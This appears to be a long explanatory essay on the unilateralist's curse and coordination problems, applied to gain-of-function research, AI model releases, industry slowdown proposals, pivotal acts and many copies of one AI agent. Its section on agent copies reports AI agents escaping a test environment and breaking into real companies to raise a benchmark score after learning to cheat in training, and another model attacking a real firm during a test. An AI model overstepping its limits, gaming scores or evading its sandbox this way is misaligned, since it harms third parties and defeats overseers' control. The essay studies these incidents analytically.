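Even a norm that governs only actions might discourage independent thought, because people who must always defer may stop forming views of their own. The group would then lose the independent judgment that makes its members worth consulting. If a claim starts at even odds and three forecasters with independent evidence each put it at 70 per cent, their combined evidence supports a probability of about 93 per cent, but if all three are repeating the same adviser, the probability stays at 70 per cent.

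A commenter on the essay describes a case in which a majority vote misleads. Nine-tenths of a population take their opinion from one guru, while the remaining tenth, who follow many different teachers, all think he is wrong. A vote would favour the guru, even though his side contains only one independent judgement. The commenter's advice is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' idea of defying in thought while complying in action.

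The distinction works well for the aerosols, because a scientist can argue publicly for releasing them without doing so, but less well when the disputed act is itself a statement. The Church objected to Galileo's promoting his theory, so a rule that let him think freely but required him to defer before speaking would have silenced him. A narrower rule would leave opinions and arguments free and restrict only details that enable harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, propose something similar for biologists, who would try to foresee a hazard before starting the work, ask how far the results would help good and bad actors, and publish in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Scientists would keep the sequence of an airborne HIV variant secret, but could still argue openly about whether such work should go on.

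### Where institutions catch mistakes

Armstrong accepts the model but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions have adapted to individual error. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects, while rivals run similar searches. He thinks she should almost certainly pass the drug on, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch side effects. In a market, an entrepreneur with an unpopular idea will probably fail, but society gains from having many people try. Courts, politics and universities likewise make use of people's biases by setting them against each other.

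Such decisions are not really initiatives in the model's sense, because nobody can impose the result alone. The researcher can start a process, but others have to approve each later stage.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has not built such protections. One such area is *tail risk*, a small chance of an extreme disaster. These disasters are so rare that institutions get little practice in preventing them. Assessors also have little data and must rely on theoretical models, so their estimates vary more, which strengthens the curse.

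Acting alone is also more likely to do harm when regulation is weak. In the 1920s governments were poorly equipped to control pollution, and leaded petrol did enormous harm. Armstrong argues that its designer should have taken more care because nobody else would catch a mistake. That seems right, although the makers also stood to profit, so misjudgement may not have been the main problem. Biotechnology has a similar gap in regulation today. *Risky Business*, a statement from NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, cited the horsepox paper as evidence that government oversight was lagging behind the science.

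New technologies often arrive before there are any rules for them. Armstrong worries more about large technology companies than small ones, because a product that millions already enjoy is hard to ban even if it harms others. He names future artificial intelligence as a case that combines all three problems.

His argument explains why a lone nation might well refrain from releasing aerosols, since negotiation and the threat of retaliation already restrain governments. The argument depends on those restraints keeping up with what individuals can do. As a technology gets cheaper, a laboratory may be able to decide on its own to take a step that once needed a government's approval.

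### A test for acting alone

The case for extra restraint is strongest when six conditions hold. The table applies them to two of Armstrong's examples. One is an experiment that makes a flu virus more dangerous to study it, assuming that other laboratories have decided against the experiment for safety reasons. The other is the malaria molecule.

| Condition | Flu experiment | Malaria molecule |
|---|---|---|
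| Shared aim | Yes: researchers and critics want fewer deaths | Largely, though researchers also compete |
| Many able actors | Yes: several laboratories have the skill | Yes: many people run such searches |
| Independent error | Largely: with few data, assessors rely on different models | Largely |
| Large, irreversible downside | Yes: an escaped virus could cause a pandemic | No: development can stop at any stage |
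| Weak existing brakes | Yes: reviewers' methods suit ordinary research | No: trials look for side effects |
| Silence reflects a considered judgement | Yes: others declined for safety reasons | Unclear: rivals may not have found it |

Each condition affects the decision in a different way, so they can't simply be added up. If others want a different outcome, their refusal may be weak evidence of whether the step is good. If the downside is small and reversible, people will usually learn more from a trial than from more discussion. If existing checks are strong, further restraint may be excessive. If nobody else has considered the step, their inaction is no evidence against it, but the actor can ask them before doing anything permanent.

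The test cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. Austin would have found no considered opposition to his rabbits and no independent judgement to correct him, so he would still have released them. He would have done better to look for evidence of what wild rabbits had done elsewhere than to ask his neighbours.

By this test, the laboratory should wait before running the flu experiment, because it can still run it next year but cannot recall an escaped virus. It should ask the others why they declined and submit the plan to reviewers who have no stake in the work and who understand rare disasters. It should go ahead only if the reviewers find an error in the others' reasons or a safer way to get most of the knowledge. The review needs a deadline, because people could die as a result of the delay if a natural pandemic comes first.

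By this test, a researcher should send the malaria molecule on. Suppose the drug would do harm, with V* = −1, and twenty researchers can each send it on. Under the naive rule, at least one does so 96.8 per cent of the time. If the drug must then pass three stages, each with an independent 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, it reaches patients about 0.4 per cent of the time. A researcher who planned to sell the molecule directly to patients would bypass those stages, so by the same test she should wait.

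## Decisions in AI that one actor can take for everyone

An AI developer who publishes a method or a model usually needs nobody's approval and cannot take it back afterwards, whereas a researcher who passes on a malaria molecule can count on other people to test it before patients take it. One company that carries on can also defeat the others' efforts to slow AI down. Both decisions, to publish and to carry on, have the structure that produces the unilateralist's curse. But AI companies also compete for customers, investors and staff, so a step that looks like an honest misjudgement may instead have served the company's own interests. As with the fishers and the twenty nations, one way to tell is to ask whether the parties would still disagree if they all knew the truth about the risks.

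### Publishing research that can be misused

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It at first published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

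Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained one and announced that he would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He reasoned that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should by then have a habit of taking such concerns seriously. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size copy. They argued that many people could replicate the model and that researchers needed such models to counter machine-written text.

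This is close to a pure case of the curse. Everyone involved claimed to want the public to be safe, several people could publish the model, and one release was enough to decide for everyone. Leahy held back, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but this didn't change the outcome because others could also publish. The early release did no obvious harm, so Gokaslan and Cohen may have judged GPT-2's risks more accurately than OpenAI did, but that is little evidence of what would happen with a more dangerous model. OpenAI's staged release let it watch for misuse at each size before publishing the next, which works only until someone else publishes the full model.

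Laboratories have since become more secretive, and safety is only one of their reasons. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It does publish safety research, partly because other companies can then adopt the techniques, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that sells no models, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default.

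These motives affect what outsiders can learn from a laboratory's silence. If a non-profit with nothing to sell keeps a result private, it probably thinks that publication would do harm. A company that does the same may only be protecting its lead. The four governments that kept the hydrogen bomb secret likewise had their own reasons. A researcher elsewhere who finds the same result should treat a company's silence as weaker evidence against publishing than a non-profit's.

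Once one laboratory has published a technique, the others gain little by keeping it secret. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. They follow it by reading blog posts about promising techniques, using efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and training their models on the outputs of stronger ones (*distillation*).

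Papers are hardest to judge when the safety finding is also the dangerous detail. Dawn Song, an AI researcher at Meta, mentions two examples, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both are tests that show AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Publishing such a test warns governments and software companies of the danger, but it also gives anyone who wants to train a better attacker a way to measure progress. The designers could publish the scores and keep some of the tasks private, which would preserve most of the warning. If several groups are designing similar tests, they would all have to agree to do this, since one full release would make the others' caution pointless.

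### Releasing a model's weights

An *open-weight release* goes further than a paper because it gives everyone the model's trained parameters, and so a working model. Anyone can copy, run and modify it, including by retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot withdraw it if it turns out to be harmful. In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, and in September the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service.

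If that lag holds, a laboratory that keeps a dangerous capability behind its own service has about four months before someone else can publish a model of similar strength. Suppose five other developers then reach that level one month apart, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of releasing its weights. The chance that at least one has done so rises from 20 per cent in the first month to 67 per cent by the fifth. A developer that holds back on its own may therefore delay the release by only a few weeks. The first release at a new level of capability matters much more than later ones, which add little to what people can already download.

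Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argues in *Plural AI* (2026) that wide access to AI makes the world safer. He thinks the greatest danger is concentrated power, and compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church had to keep full control of the presses because they could spread serious evils. Naam thinks the pope was right to be afraid, but for the Church itself. He considers several competing closed laboratories much safer than one, and open weights safer still. He would also like developers to have their models check one another.

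Naam argues that people who run websites and other systems need capable AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, and that they can't all wait for a few companies to help them. He expects intrusions to get worse for now, because attackers adapt faster than defenders, but he expects software defence to have the advantage in the long run. He adds that many current attacks come from people who get around the safeguards on closed commercial models, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse.

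That last point is true, but a company can repair a closed model's safeguards or cut off an abusive customer, and nobody can do either once the weights are public. Naam's own forecast is also a reason for delay. If attackers have a temporary advantage, a developer could first give a powerful new model to the people who maintain important software, and publish the weights after they had used it. This would keep most of the benefit he describes. But all the developers with similarly capable models would have to wait, and someone would have to choose which defenders get early access, which is the sort of power Naam distrusts.

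Part of this dispute is about facts. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. If he and his critics knew whether such a model was coming, they would probably agree on whether to release it, so a mistaken release by someone who shares his view would be a case of the curse.

The companies' positions are less clear. In the summer of 2026 several companies signed a letter defending open models, but Anthropic did not. According to the programmer Simon Willison, three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay that August that the power of advanced AI should not belong to a handful of companies (Mathur, 2026,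 *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

Each of these positions also benefits the company that holds it commercially. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose customers to free models of similar quality. A company that is behind, or that earns its money elsewhere, can win users and make its rivals' products less valuable by giving its models away. Some supporters of open models want a different distribution of power. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes a widely shared post, supposedly by an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which compared a superintelligent AI in Anthropic's hands to Hitler's getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Someone who believes that would release a powerful model's weights even if he accepted everything Anthropic says about misuse, so better estimates of the risk would settle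 only part of this disagreement.

### Slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter with Song's comment, appeared in July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of AI research and that progress would outrun human control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of deliberately slowing that progress. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz reported the next day, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

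If a slowdown works only when every leading laboratory joins, any one of them can block it, and honest error alone would often defeat a worthwhile slowdown. But the signatories blamed competition, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem in the same way. In an example from an opinion article in the Financial Express, OpenAI may lose its lead if it tests its next model for six more months while Anthropic and Google continue at full speed. OpenAI might therefore refuse to go first even if it understood the danger perfectly.

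The model can separate refusals caused by misjudgement from refusals caused by private loss. Suppose a slowdown is worth +1 to the world, all five leading laboratories must join, and each would lose 0.5 by joining. At least one then refuses 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent if they lose nothing. Better information would still solve the problem, because a laboratory that knew the true value would see a net gain of 0.5 and join. If each laboratory lost 1.5 instead, all five would refuse even with perfect information, and a law or a payment would be needed to change the loss from joining.

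Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked other companies' computers, and he feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that even an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

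He divided his plan according to who would have to agree. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators, who would have much the same access as employees and could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Limiting the speed of progress would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, in some cases with government support, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on such limits. An agreement that included China would require governments to negotiate and find ways to verify compliance.

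The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei. He later stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI had already begun to write *safety cases*, reasoned arguments that the work is safe, before training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman thought that companies needed the government's help mainly with international coordination.

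### Whether one laboratory can slow down alone

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In a post quoted in the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier, so they can slow down without anybody's permission if their unreleased models are dangerous. He added that caution was also good business, because they would face heavy liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He said that if they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he would take it as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors.

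The size of a laboratory's lead limits how long it can delay the frontier by pausing alone. Suppose the leading laboratory is two months ahead of the next. If it pauses for six weeks, the world's most capable model arrives six weeks later. If it pauses for six months, a rival catches up after two, and during the other four the laboratory falls behind without delaying the frontier any further. Sacks is therefore right that leaders can slow down by themselves for a short time. But a laboratory that asks for common rules may still be sincere, because Amodei hopes to gain a year or more, and few leads are long enough for one laboratory to do that alone.

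Zuckerberg agreed that laboratories should move only as fast as is safe, but saw no need for them to coordinate. He believed that users will avoid agents that do not follow instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* reports that he thought any laboratory that neglected alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) would fall behind.

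In his example, Meta bore the cost of a delay by itself, presumably because an unsafe product would have hurt its own customers and reputation. This supports him, but the incentive is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster that did a hundred times that much damage would cost it no more than one that just bankrupted it. Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough.

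Others distrusted the companies that wanted to coordinate. Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set safety standards for the entire world. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, said everybody should be deeply suspicious of AI companies seeking exemptions from that law. Even an honest agreement to slow down resembles a cartel, since in both cases rivals agree to produce less than they could. Outside evaluators could help tell the two apart by checking whether the companies used the time for safety work. A vote among the leading laboratories would not address Gomez's concern, because everyone else would be affected by the result without having a vote.

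ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that Donald Trump was oversimplifying when he rejected a slowdown and said that only China would gain from it. Chinese laboratories owe perhaps six months of their progress to following American ones. If American laboratories held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on American computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability requires several times as much computing power, so giving up a large share of it would slow progress less than one might expect, and China is short of chips. If this is right, China could not defeat an American slowdown by refusing to join it. The estimate depends on how quickly Chinese researchers could advance without a leader to follow,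 which nobody has been able to observe.

Since October both companies have taken further steps, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a federal law that would forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of this rule for itself and will wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on greater capabilities. It has also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related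 work, while continuing smaller research projects.

OpenAI responded within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

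Companies can follow a common threshold only if they measure capability in the same way. OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki had called for shared measures a week earlier but admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a penalty, a company that stood to gain from crossing a threshold early would still have the same reason to do so.

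Competing interests therefore explain much of the difficulty, and the companies say so. But people with good access to the evidence also disagree widely about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a lecture series published by the podcast 80,000 Hours that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast as they could. Christiano, who was speaking for himself, thinks the industry should probably slow down now while it develops the means to slow down more sharply later. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. With estimates this far apart, somebody would probably refuse a worthwhile slowdown even if joining put them at no disadvantage.

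### One group that stops all the others

If other laboratories will not slow down, one laboratory might consider stopping them by itself. Some researchers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have discussed a *pivotal act*, in which the first group to build a sufficiently powerful AI uses it to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by disabling their computer hardware. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against planning such an act.

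Critch mainly argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Governments and rival laboratories that learn of it will see the group as a threat. They will share less with it and may hurry to build their own AI first. Members of the group will also trust each other less, because they know that a few of them would end up with enormous power over everyone else. A laboratory that expects to impose its solution by force also has less reason to practise working with others.

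He accepts that the world may need something drastic to keep dangerous AI from being built, but he denies that one group has to do all of it. A laboratory could convincingly show others what its systems can do, and governments could then set limits and enforce them on everyone. This would divide the decision among institutions that can correct one another. The laboratory would have to persuade people who did not already share its opinion, a check that a secret plan lacks.

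The unilateralist's curse is another objection to a pivotal act, which would rest on one group's judgement that the danger is real, that its own AI would do as intended, and that nobody else will solve the problem in time. If several groups could act, the most confident would act first, and no one could undo a mistake. In the standard model of the curse, an initiative has no effect until somebody takes it. Critch's argument goes further, because a group that prepares for a pivotal act may make the race worse even if it never acts.

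The strongest objection to Critch is that governments may not act in time, however good the evidence. His alternative would then fail, and a group that had ruled out acting alone would have nothing left to try. American policy in 2026 gives this objection some support, since Trump dismissed warnings from the companies that build the most advanced systems. But the White House later agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents, and several companies began to admit outside evaluators, so cooperation had not failed entirely.

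Amodei wants Anthropic to lead by example, and writes that its strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says other companies copied Anthropic's practices after job candidates told them why they had chosen it, but concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as a race for better safety, and he considers even its best practices far from adequate. Altman warned against a future in which one company uses an extraordinarily powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else.

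### When the actors are copies of one model

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, can also take a step that affects everyone. A company may run many thousands of copies of the same model at once. Suppose 10,000 copies are at work, and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of a drastic misjudgement, such as shutting down a hospital's network because it wrongly believes that the network is under attack. The chance that at least one copy does something of the kind is

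1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000,

or about 63 per cent. An error rate that would be excellent in a human employee is too high for a group of this size.

However, copies do not err independently. They have the same parameters and training, so they tend to misread a situation in the same way, as Li and Hai found. If all 10,000 copies faced the same decision, the chance that any of them acted wrongly would be close to one in 10,000, but if one did, nearly all of them would.

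In practice the copies do different jobs for different people. A model may judge 9,999 out of 10,000 situations correctly and always fail in the remaining one, perhaps because a certain combination of facts misleads it. If each of the 10,000 copies meets a situation drawn at random, the chance that at least one meets the misleading kind is again about 63 per cent, even though all the copies would respond identically to the same situation. The danger is greatest when many copies meet the misleading situation at once, for example because of a faulty instruction from the company or a deliberate attack.

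In 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos attacked a real company during a test because it had been told that it was in a simulated internet. An outside contractor had left the test connected to the real internet. Every copy given the same false description had the same reason to make the mistake. This resembles the curse, since the model would presumably have stopped if it had been told that the internet was real.

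In the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei, by contrast, Axios reported that agents escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If each agent had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of joining, only one or two would probably have done so. The agents had the same training and exchanged messages, either of which could have spread the behaviour.

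According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's model knew that it was attacking real computers, and the agents had apparently learned to cheat because they got away with it during training. Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores. An agent that wants a score more than it wants to avoid harm has a different aim from the people it works for, and better information about the harm would not stop it. This was therefore a conflict of aims, not the unilateralist's curse, and the remedy has to be training, monitoring and secure test environments.

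To guard against honest mistakes, a developer might require a second AI to approve any drastic step. Suppose a model wrongly approves a harmful step 15.9 per cent of the time. If the second AI is a copy that makes the same errors, both will still approve the step 15.9 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, both will approve it 2.5 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.6, about what Li and Hai found between models from different families, both would approve it about 7 per cent of the time. Having developers check one another's models, as Naam suggests, would therefore help, though much less than independent judgement would.

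Developers can also train a model to avoid acting alone. Anthropic does this with its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants them to think and behave. Under this document, Claude should strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour and cooperation with the people it works for. If it believes something is badly wrong, it should raise its concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

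The constitution's reasons closely match the analysis of the curse. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, so it may not know whether an apparent problem has an innocent explanation or whether others are already dealing with it. It often cannot check a claim, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Because every copy of a model has the same parameters, the copies' choices are highly correlated, and consistent mistakes add up.

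Refusal is the only independent action that the constitution encourages, and only in some cases. People who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Under the constitution, Claude is therefore meant to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help. Copies of Claude tend to make the same choices, which is an advantage here because a would-be dictator could not just look for a more willing copy. It would also make a mistaken refusal hard to get around, although a person can usually turn to another model or do the work without AI.

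This restraint has a drawback when an AI is right. Suppose Claude discovers a serious fraud while working on a company's accounts, and its employer ignores its concerns. A conscientious human accountant might report the fraud to the authorities. In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to rule this out for now because it thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has not set up ways to handle such reports. Anthropic accepts that this means Claude will sometimes do less than an exemplary human professional would.

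## When several actors do the same work, or none does it

Holding back does no harm if somebody else deals with the problem. But if every actor holds back because they expect another to act, the problem remains, and if they all act, several may do the same job. Both can happen even when the actors want the same thing and judge its value correctly.

Suppose ten research teams each pick one of ten equally good projects at random, without knowing what the others have picked. A project is left out if all ten teams pick something else, which has probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. On average, the teams cover 6.5 projects and neglect 3.5. The chance that they cover all ten is about one in 2,800.

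Telling teams what the others have chosen helps more than adding teams. Twenty teams that each choose one of ten projects at random cover 8.8 projects on average. Ten teams cover 9.1 on average if five choose at random and the other five then each take a different project from those left. If each team sees every earlier choice, ten teams can cover all ten projects.

The teams usually do worse if they agree on which project is best, because they all choose it. Suppose the ten projects are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and that a second team adds nothing to a project. If the ten teams choose at random, they complete work worth 35.8 on average, out of a possible 55. If they all choose the best project, they complete only 10. Choosing the same project is better than choosing at random only if that project is worth more than about 65 per cent of the total.

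Disagreement, which is harmful in the unilateralist's curse, is useful here because it spreads the teams across more projects. If each team has an even chance of recognising the best project and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, the ten teams cover 4.9 projects on average instead of one. Correlated errors reduce this benefit, because teams that make the same mistake choose the same project.

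Real teams have good reason to converge on the same work. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that researchers often know the same open problems and the same ways of attacking them, because so much scientific knowledge is public. A team that has thought of an obvious next experiment should expect others to have thought of it too.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Every team in the example of the ten projects does something, but people can often leave a job to somebody else. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) describes a driver who passes a broken traffic signal on a busy road. If another driver phones the authorities, her own call is wasted, but if all the drivers expect someone else to call, nobody reports the fault.

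Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N people can act at a cost c. If at least one acts, everybody receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. They all decide at once, without communicating.

Let q be the probability that each person abstains. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who abstains gets b unless the other N − 1 people all abstain as well, so she expects b × (1 − q^(N − 1)). If one of these were larger, everybody would choose the same option, and each would then do better by switching. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, the two must therefore be equal, which gives

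q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)).

The chance that nobody acts is q^N. If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows:

| People (N) | Each abstains | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 66.9% | 13.4% | 33.1% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 16.7% | 32.7% | 50.5% |
| 20 | 91.9% | 18.4% | 32.5% | 49.1% |

The same group will sometimes leave the job undone and sometimes duplicate it. With ten people, nobody does the job one time in six, exactly one person does it a third of the time, and two or more do it about half the time, so at least one of them makes an unnecessary effort.

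A lone person would always act, because the benefit exceeds the cost. In a group, each person's expected payoff is only the benefit minus the cost, b − c. She would get the same by always acting, so the chance of leaving the job to someone else gains her nothing on average. Larger groups are also more likely to do nothing, whereas in the basic model of the unilateralist's curse they are more likely to act. The results differ because acting has no cost in that model, so nobody has a reason to wait for someone else.

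Diekmann presents the dilemma as a problem of free riding, but people who care about everyone's costs as much as their own face it too. Suppose all ten want to maximize the total benefit minus everyone's costs. One person's choice doesn't change the others' costs, so her comparison between acting and abstaining is the same as before, and the same formula applies. The formula also gives the best result that ten people can reach if they all follow the same rule and cannot communicate.

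When the actors are more dedicated, most of the cases in which nobody would have done the work become cases in which several do it. If what an actor gives up by acting is worth only 1 per cent of the benefit, the chance that none of the ten acts falls to 0.6 per cent, but two or more act 95 per cent of the time. What a research team gives up includes the other project it could have done, so the duplication may still be a considerable waste.

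People can solve the problem by using a small difference between them that everyone knows about. For example, they can agree that the person whose name comes first in the alphabet will act. Such a rule works better here than for the curse, because they already know that the job is worth doing and need only choose who does it. The rule fails if the chosen person drops out without telling anyone. If she finishes the job only 70 per cent of the time and the rest stay away, the job goes undone 30 per cent of the time, more often than if they had all decided separately.

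Some people would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. Bergstrom and colleagues looked for them in an experiment in which all but one member of each group received a $10 bonus. Any member with a bonus could volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help the one without, and only the first volunteer paid. Someone who only wanted that person to get help should have waited until the last moment, so volunteering immediately suggested that they wanted to be the one who helped.

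Between 15 and 36 per cent of participants did this. The share was highest when helping was cheap and publicly recognised, and lowest when it was expensive and anonymous. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people explain why Wikipedia, the Linux operating system and blood banks don't run out of volunteers.

If each of ten potential volunteers has a 22 per cent chance of being this eager, at least one comes forward 92 per cent of the time, and two or more do so 68 per cent of the time. The extra volunteers in the experiment paid nothing, but researchers who can't see that somebody else has started would each spend months on the work.

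### Donors who wait for each other

Donors can often see what others give before they decide, which gives them a reason to wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two hypothetical donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they can give their own money to something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, would like them to be honest and pay half each.

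It faced the problem itself because it advised Good Ventures, a foundation that expected to give slightly more to the recommended charities than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the year and brought every charity up to its target, individual donors could not have affected how much any charity received. A donor's dollar to one charity would only have freed a dollar of the foundation's money for another. So Good Ventures announced its grants before most people gave.

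GiveWell also had to decide how to treat a donor's planned $1 million gift to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor put the maximum at $8.3 million. If GiveWell took the gift fully into account, it would recommend $1 million less from others, and SCI would end up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. They settled on the midpoint, $6.8 million, so telling GiveWell about the gift cost SCI about $500,000 instead of $1 million.

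This happens largely because Alice and Bob disagree. If they had the same priorities and the same opinion of every charity, neither would care who filled the first gap, because the other's money would go to the charity they both ranked next. Each gains by waiting only because their second choices differ. In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson suggests that one of them fund the first charity in full and that they choose the next one together, since they would probably choose better by pooling their information.

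A large donor can also pay what it considers its fair share of a charity's funding gap and leave the rest to others. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaking organisation, the economist Nageeb Ali calls this unusual but defensible, because it coordinates donors without anyone having to talk to each one, and it doesn't discourage small donors from giving. But if the large donor pays half and the others together pay only 30 per cent, a fifth of the gap remains unfilled.

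Money is easier to divide than a research team. In an example from the EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination*, two donors each have $10,000, and each of two charities can use $10,000 well. If each donor picks one charity at random, there is a 50 per cent chance that both pick the same one and the other gets nothing. They could avoid this without speaking to each other by each giving $5,000 to each charity.

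Dividing the money fails when a project needs a minimum amount to achieve anything. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) tested this in a laboratory in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*. A project paid out only if total contributions to it reached a threshold, and otherwise donors lost their money. Groups that could choose among four identical projects gave less than groups with only one, and reached the threshold less often. When one of the four was clearly better, people gave almost exactly as they did when it was the only project.

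A common ranking therefore helps when a project needs many contributors, as these donors' projects do, and wastes work when a project needs only one, as with the ten research teams. But the ranking has to be based on merit. When four projects were identical, featuring one of them on the screen seemed to help a little, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

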